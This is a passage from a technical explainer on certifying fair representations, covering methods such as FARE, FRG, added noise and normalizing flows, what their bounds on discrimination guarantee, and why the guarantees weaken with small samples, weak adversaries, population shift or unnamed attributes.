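| Upper limit on that share, from a sample | 57.4% | 52.3% | 62.4% |

The best probe predicts "man" in cell 1 and "woman" in cell 3, and can predict either in cell 2. Its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.55. The theorem linking the two metrics implies that no classifier built on these cells can have a discrimination above 2 × 0.55 − 1 = 0.1. A bank that approves only people in cell 1 reaches this limit.

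The producer doesn't know these probabilities and has to estimate them, which takes three steps:

1. From the training data, estimate how common each group is, with a confidence interval. (The example skips this by assuming that the groups are equally common.)
2. From people whom the encoder has never seen, estimate each group's share of each cell, and take the upper end of an exact binomial confidence interval. The last row of the table assumes 10,000 people whose shares happen to match the true ones.
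3. From a third set of people, estimate how many land in each cell, and average the upper limits accordingly. With another 10,000 people this gives 57.1%, plus 0.2 points for the uncertainty about the cells' sizes.

The certificate is therefore 2 × 0.573 − 1, or about 0.146. Jovanović and colleagues allow a total error probability of 5% and divide it among the steps, giving most of it to the second, so that all the limits hold at the same time with 95% confidence.

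Sampling error added almost half as much again to the true cap of 0.1. The size of the sample makes a large difference:

| People in each of the last two sets | Certificate |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.24 |
| 10,000 | 0.15 |
| 100,000 | 0.11 |

A small sample therefore gives a weaker promise. With a probe, too little data can make a representation look more invariant than it is.

For a factor with more than two values, the producer repeats the procedure for every pair of values and divides the error probability among the pairs. For the 50 products, the producer would need 1,225 certificates, each based only on the reviews of two products.

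### What the certificates cost

Jovanović and colleagues tested FARE on predicting whether Californians earn more than $50,000, with sex as S. Guessing the more common answer is right 64% of the time. The table shows two settings, one that favours mixed cells and one that favours accuracy:

| Most cells allowed | Accuracy, mixed cells | Measured discrimination | Certificate | Accuracy, accurate cells | Measured discrimination | Certificate |
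|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 8 | 77.3% | 0.007 | 0.041 | 80.2% | 0.080 | 0.163 |
| 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

More cells preserve more information about income but give a higher certificate. In the accuracy-focused setting, going from 3 cells to 50 more than doubled the certificate, even though it lowered the discrimination of the one classifier measured. Part of that rise is sampling error, since each cell contains fewer people. Part of it may be real, because finer cells also help a hostile user separate the groups.

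The most accurate versions of FARE were only slightly less accurate than a classifier trained on the raw data, by at most 1.5 percentage points, but they also had the weakest certificates. Smola and Smola derive the best combination of fairness and predictive signal that any representation can achieve. The more the groups' base rates differ, the more fairness a producer must give up to keep the same signal.

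On the health records, with age group as S, one FARE representation had a measured discrimination of 0.262 and a certificate of 0.391. Jovanović and colleagues trained 24 further classifiers on it, half of them to predict the age group. Some discriminated more than the original classifier, but all stayed below 0.391.

The results were weaker when the representation had to serve new tasks. For five medical conditions, the researchers picked the most accurate version of FARE whose measured discrimination was at most 0.05. The certificates ranged from 0.12 to 0.57. A certificate of 0.57 is valid, but it is of little use to a regulator because it would allow approval rates to differ by 57 percentage points.

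Jovanović and colleagues also set out five requirements for a practical certificate:

1. It holds with high probability for the sample that the producer actually collected. A bound on the average over all possible samples isn't enough.
2. It holds for a sample of limited size.
3. It makes no assumptions about the distribution of the data.
4. It makes no assumptions about the downstream classifier.
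5. Someone has computed it on realistic data, and the value is below 1.

The fourth rules out usable information, which covers only a chosen family of observers. It also rules out a newer bound from *FairSplit* (October 2026), which uses the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion and the number of dimensions to limit the gap between groups in a model's average outputs. An engineer can compute this bound after training, but its proof relies on the weights of the model's own linear classifier, so the bound does not cover a classifier that someone else trains later.

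### Certifying with a trained adversary

FARE's certificates were often several times larger than the limits that Luo and colleagues wanted to guarantee. They also wanted users to choose the limit themselves. In their method, FRG, the user specifies the largest acceptable discrimination, ε, and an acceptable probability of failure, δ. The procedure is as follows:

1. Divide the training data into two parts. In the experiments, the first had 90% of the people and the second 10%.
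2. On the first part, train an encoder to preserve as much of the input as possible while keeping an estimated upper limit on discrimination below ε. An adversary trained alongside the encoder supplies the estimate.
3. Freeze the encoder and train a separate adversary on the first part to predict S from H.
4. Run this adversary on the second part, and compute a confidence interval for the difference between the groups in how often it predicts S = 1.
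5. If the whole interval lies between −ε and ε, release the encoder. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The procedure doesn't test another encoder after one fails. If it kept testing candidates on the same people, one would eventually pass by luck.

FRG doesn't have to list the possible values of H, so the representation can be a vector of continuous numbers. Luo and colleagues compared it with six other methods, including FARE and the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, on the Adult, health and Californian income data. They trained every method 20 times at each of several values of ε, with δ set to 0.1. FRG kept the measured discrimination within the limit in at least 90% of the runs and returned a solution at least 90% of the time. Most of the other methods exceeded the limit more often, especially when ε was small or when the downstream task was to predict S itself. FARE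 also stayed within the limit, but its representations tended to be less useful for prediction.

Twenty runs are few for checking a failure rate of 10%. Even a method that never failed in 20 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee assumes an optimal adversary. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error in the adversary's score, but not for the possibility of a better adversary. Suppose the best possible probe has a balanced accuracy of 60%, so the true cap on discrimination is 0.2, but the trained adversary reaches only 52%, which gives a discrimination of 0.04. With 1,500 people from each group, the interval extends about 0.03 in either direction, so its upper end is typically 0.07. A user who asked for ε = 0.08 would usually receive this encoder, although a hostile classifier could reach two and a half times the promised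 limit.

More data makes this worse. With 15,000 people from each group, the interval extends only about 0.01 from 0.04, so the encoder passes almost every time. The actual failure probability could therefore be close to 100%, rather than the stated 10%. In the extreme case of the two-prototype representation, an ordinary logistic regression adversary would find no gap, although the true cap is 1.

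Luo and colleagues list the assumption among their limitations. They considered theoretical upper bounds that avoid it, but found them too loose to preserve useful representations. Their experiments give some reason to think that the adversaries were good enough on these three datasets, since later classifiers trained to predict S rarely exceeded the limit, but this evidence is also limited to the particular classifiers tried. FRG is a careful fresh-probe audit with a valid allowance for sampling error, and it satisfies the fourth requirement only if its adversary is close to the best possible.

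### Adding noise to the representation

Gitiaux and Rangwala (2020), in *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations*, prove that for many ordinary encoders no finite sample is enough to estimate the best probe. For example, an encoder might have a million equally common outputs, each assigned to a single group by a coin flip. H then determines S exactly, so d is 1. An auditor with 10,000 examples has seen about 1% of the outputs and can only guess the group for the rest. If the encoder gives every possible input its own vector, the number of outputs has no limit, and the auditor may learn nothing.

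FARE avoids this by allowing only a few outputs. Gitiaux and Rangwala keep a continuous representation and add random Gaussian noise to every vector before releasing it. Each released vector could then have come from many different people, so what the auditor learns from one person carries over to others nearby. The average error in estimating d is at most

2 × exp(L² / 2σ²) × (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁),

where L is the length of the longest vector before the noise, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in the two groups. The number of dimensions doesn't appear, which is an attractive feature for representations with hundreds of them.

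The exponential makes the bound very sensitive to the amount of noise. With 10,000 people in each group:

| Longest vector divided by noise level | Largest average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 119 |

An error bound of 119 guarantees nothing when the error can only range from 0 to 1. Useful bounds require noise about as large as the representation itself.

The method still helped in practice. Gitiaux and Rangwala compared an auditor's estimate of discrimination with the discrimination a later classifier achieved on new data. The first dataset contained two spiral surfaces, one for each group, and the second contained images of simple shapes. For adversarial training, the table shows the variant with an ordinary cross-entropy loss.

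| Data and method | Auditor's estimate | Later classifier | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals, adversarial training | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.09 |
| Spirals, added noise | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.19 |
| Shapes, adversarial training | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.01 |
| Shapes, added noise | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Noise brought the two scores much closer together but made the reconstruction of the spirals much worse. The later classifier still scored above the auditor's estimate on both datasets, so the estimate was not an upper bound there. Jovanović and colleagues don't count the theorem as a practical certificate because it limits only the average error over samples. They add that the longest vector a neural network can produce is too hard to compute exactly.

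### Computing the best probe from densities

*Fair Normalizing Flows* (Balunović, Ruoss and Vechev, 2021) trains a separate normalizing flow, a neural network whose every step can be reversed, for each of two groups. If the producer knows how likely each input is within a group, the change-of-variables formula gives the exact likelihood of each representation within that group. The best probe picks the group in which the representation is more likely, so the producer can run it without having to search for it.

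On the Adult dataset, the calculated limit on any attacker's accuracy at recovering gender was 61.1%, which corresponds to a discrimination of 0.22. The attacker that Balunović and colleagues trained reached 59.6%. Accuracy at predicting income was 84.4%, compared with about 86% for three adversarial methods. Attackers from outside the families used in training recovered gender from those three methods' representations with 74.5% to 85.2% accuracy. For Roy and Boddeti's method, an attacker of the kind used in training reached 50% accuracy, and one of another kind reached 85.2%.

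But the 61.1% limit applies to the estimated distribution of the inputs, and the real distribution may differ. If each group's estimate is within a total variation distance of 0.1 of the truth, the cap on discrimination rises by up to 0.2, from 0.22 to 0.42. Balunović and colleagues prove this relation but say that computing the estimation error is often intractable. In their experiments, no trained attacker clearly exceeded the calculated limit. This is encouraging, but trained attackers again give only a lower bound on what the best possible attacker could achieve.

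Two other features restrict where a producer can use flows. The encoder has to know each person's group to choose the right flow, so the bank would need every applicant's gender. The flows are also reversible, so the representation can hide a person's group from someone who doesn't know it, but it keeps all the other information in the input. Anyone who has the encoder and knows the person's group can reconstruct the whole input.

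### When the population changes

Even a perfect certificate holds only for the population the producer sampled. *Impossibility results for fair representations* proves this by constructing a different population. If a classifier doesn't give everyone the same answer, some people in one group must get "yes" and some in the other "no", or the reverse. In a population made up only of those people, discrimination is 1.

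In the three-cell example, suppose the bank opens a branch where all male applicants fall in cell 1 and all female applicants in cell 3. A lender who approves only applicants in cell 1 now approves every man and no woman at that branch, although the encoder's certificate is still 0.146.

The paper illustrates the problem with a bank branch that has 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, when the producer's data had 10,000 and 20,000. The certificate fails when the men or women who apply at the branch are different in kind from those in the producer's data. A different ratio of men to women is not enough by itself, because discrimination compares rates within each group.

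A producer who can limit the shift in the inputs can still give a cap. If the men's and women's inputs each shift by a total variation distance of at most 0.05, the cap rises by at most 0.1. The same inequality accounts for errors in the flows' density estimates. But the size of the shift is hard to know in advance. Jovanović and colleagues trained FARE on Californian data from 2015, evaluated it on data from 2016, and found some degradation, though one year in one state is a mild test compared with a new market.

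For conditional independence, FARE can certify the gaps among people with the same label by running its procedure separately within each label, but this covers only the task whose labels the producer has. *Impossibility results for fair representations* considers two tasks on the same population, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will stay in a job. It shows that if the tasks are neither identical nor exact opposites, and the groups' base rates differ on at least one, no representation can both allow perfect prediction of the two tasks and guarantee equalized odds for every classifier on both. This is because a perfect classifier for one task is also a possible classifier for the other.

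### Attributes that the certificate doesn't name

Some privacy researchers have hoped for a stronger guarantee, that H supports the intended task and reveals nothing else. Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024), in *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, prove that this is impossible if every label has some chance of being correct for every input, which is often the case. They compare two observers trying to guess an attribute of a person, one who knows only the label Y and one who also has H.

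Suppose H raises the accuracy of predicting Y from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6. The theorem then implies that, however the encoder is trained, the observer with H predicts some attribute at least about 1.6 times as accurately as the observer without it.

The attribute in the theorem may be of no practical interest, so Stadler and colleagues also tested ordinary attributes. They trained a network to predict each of 12 labels, such as "smiling" and "heavy makeup", on about 13,000 photographs of faces. For every task, the network's last layer leaked at least one other attribute by more than it helped with the task. They then used adversarial training to suppress the attribute that had leaked most. Its leakage fell, but in every case some other attribute still leaked by more than the representation helped with the task.

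The result doesn't apply when the input fully determines the label, because an encoder could then output only the label. It also doesn't conflict with FARE, whose certificates concern one named factor. A low certified bound for gender is no evidence about ethnicity or disability, and separate certificates for each would not cover their combinations. To cover ten yes-or-no attributes together, a producer has to define S as all 1,024 combinations. FARE would then have to compare more than half a million pairs of groups, and many of the groups would contain hardly any people.
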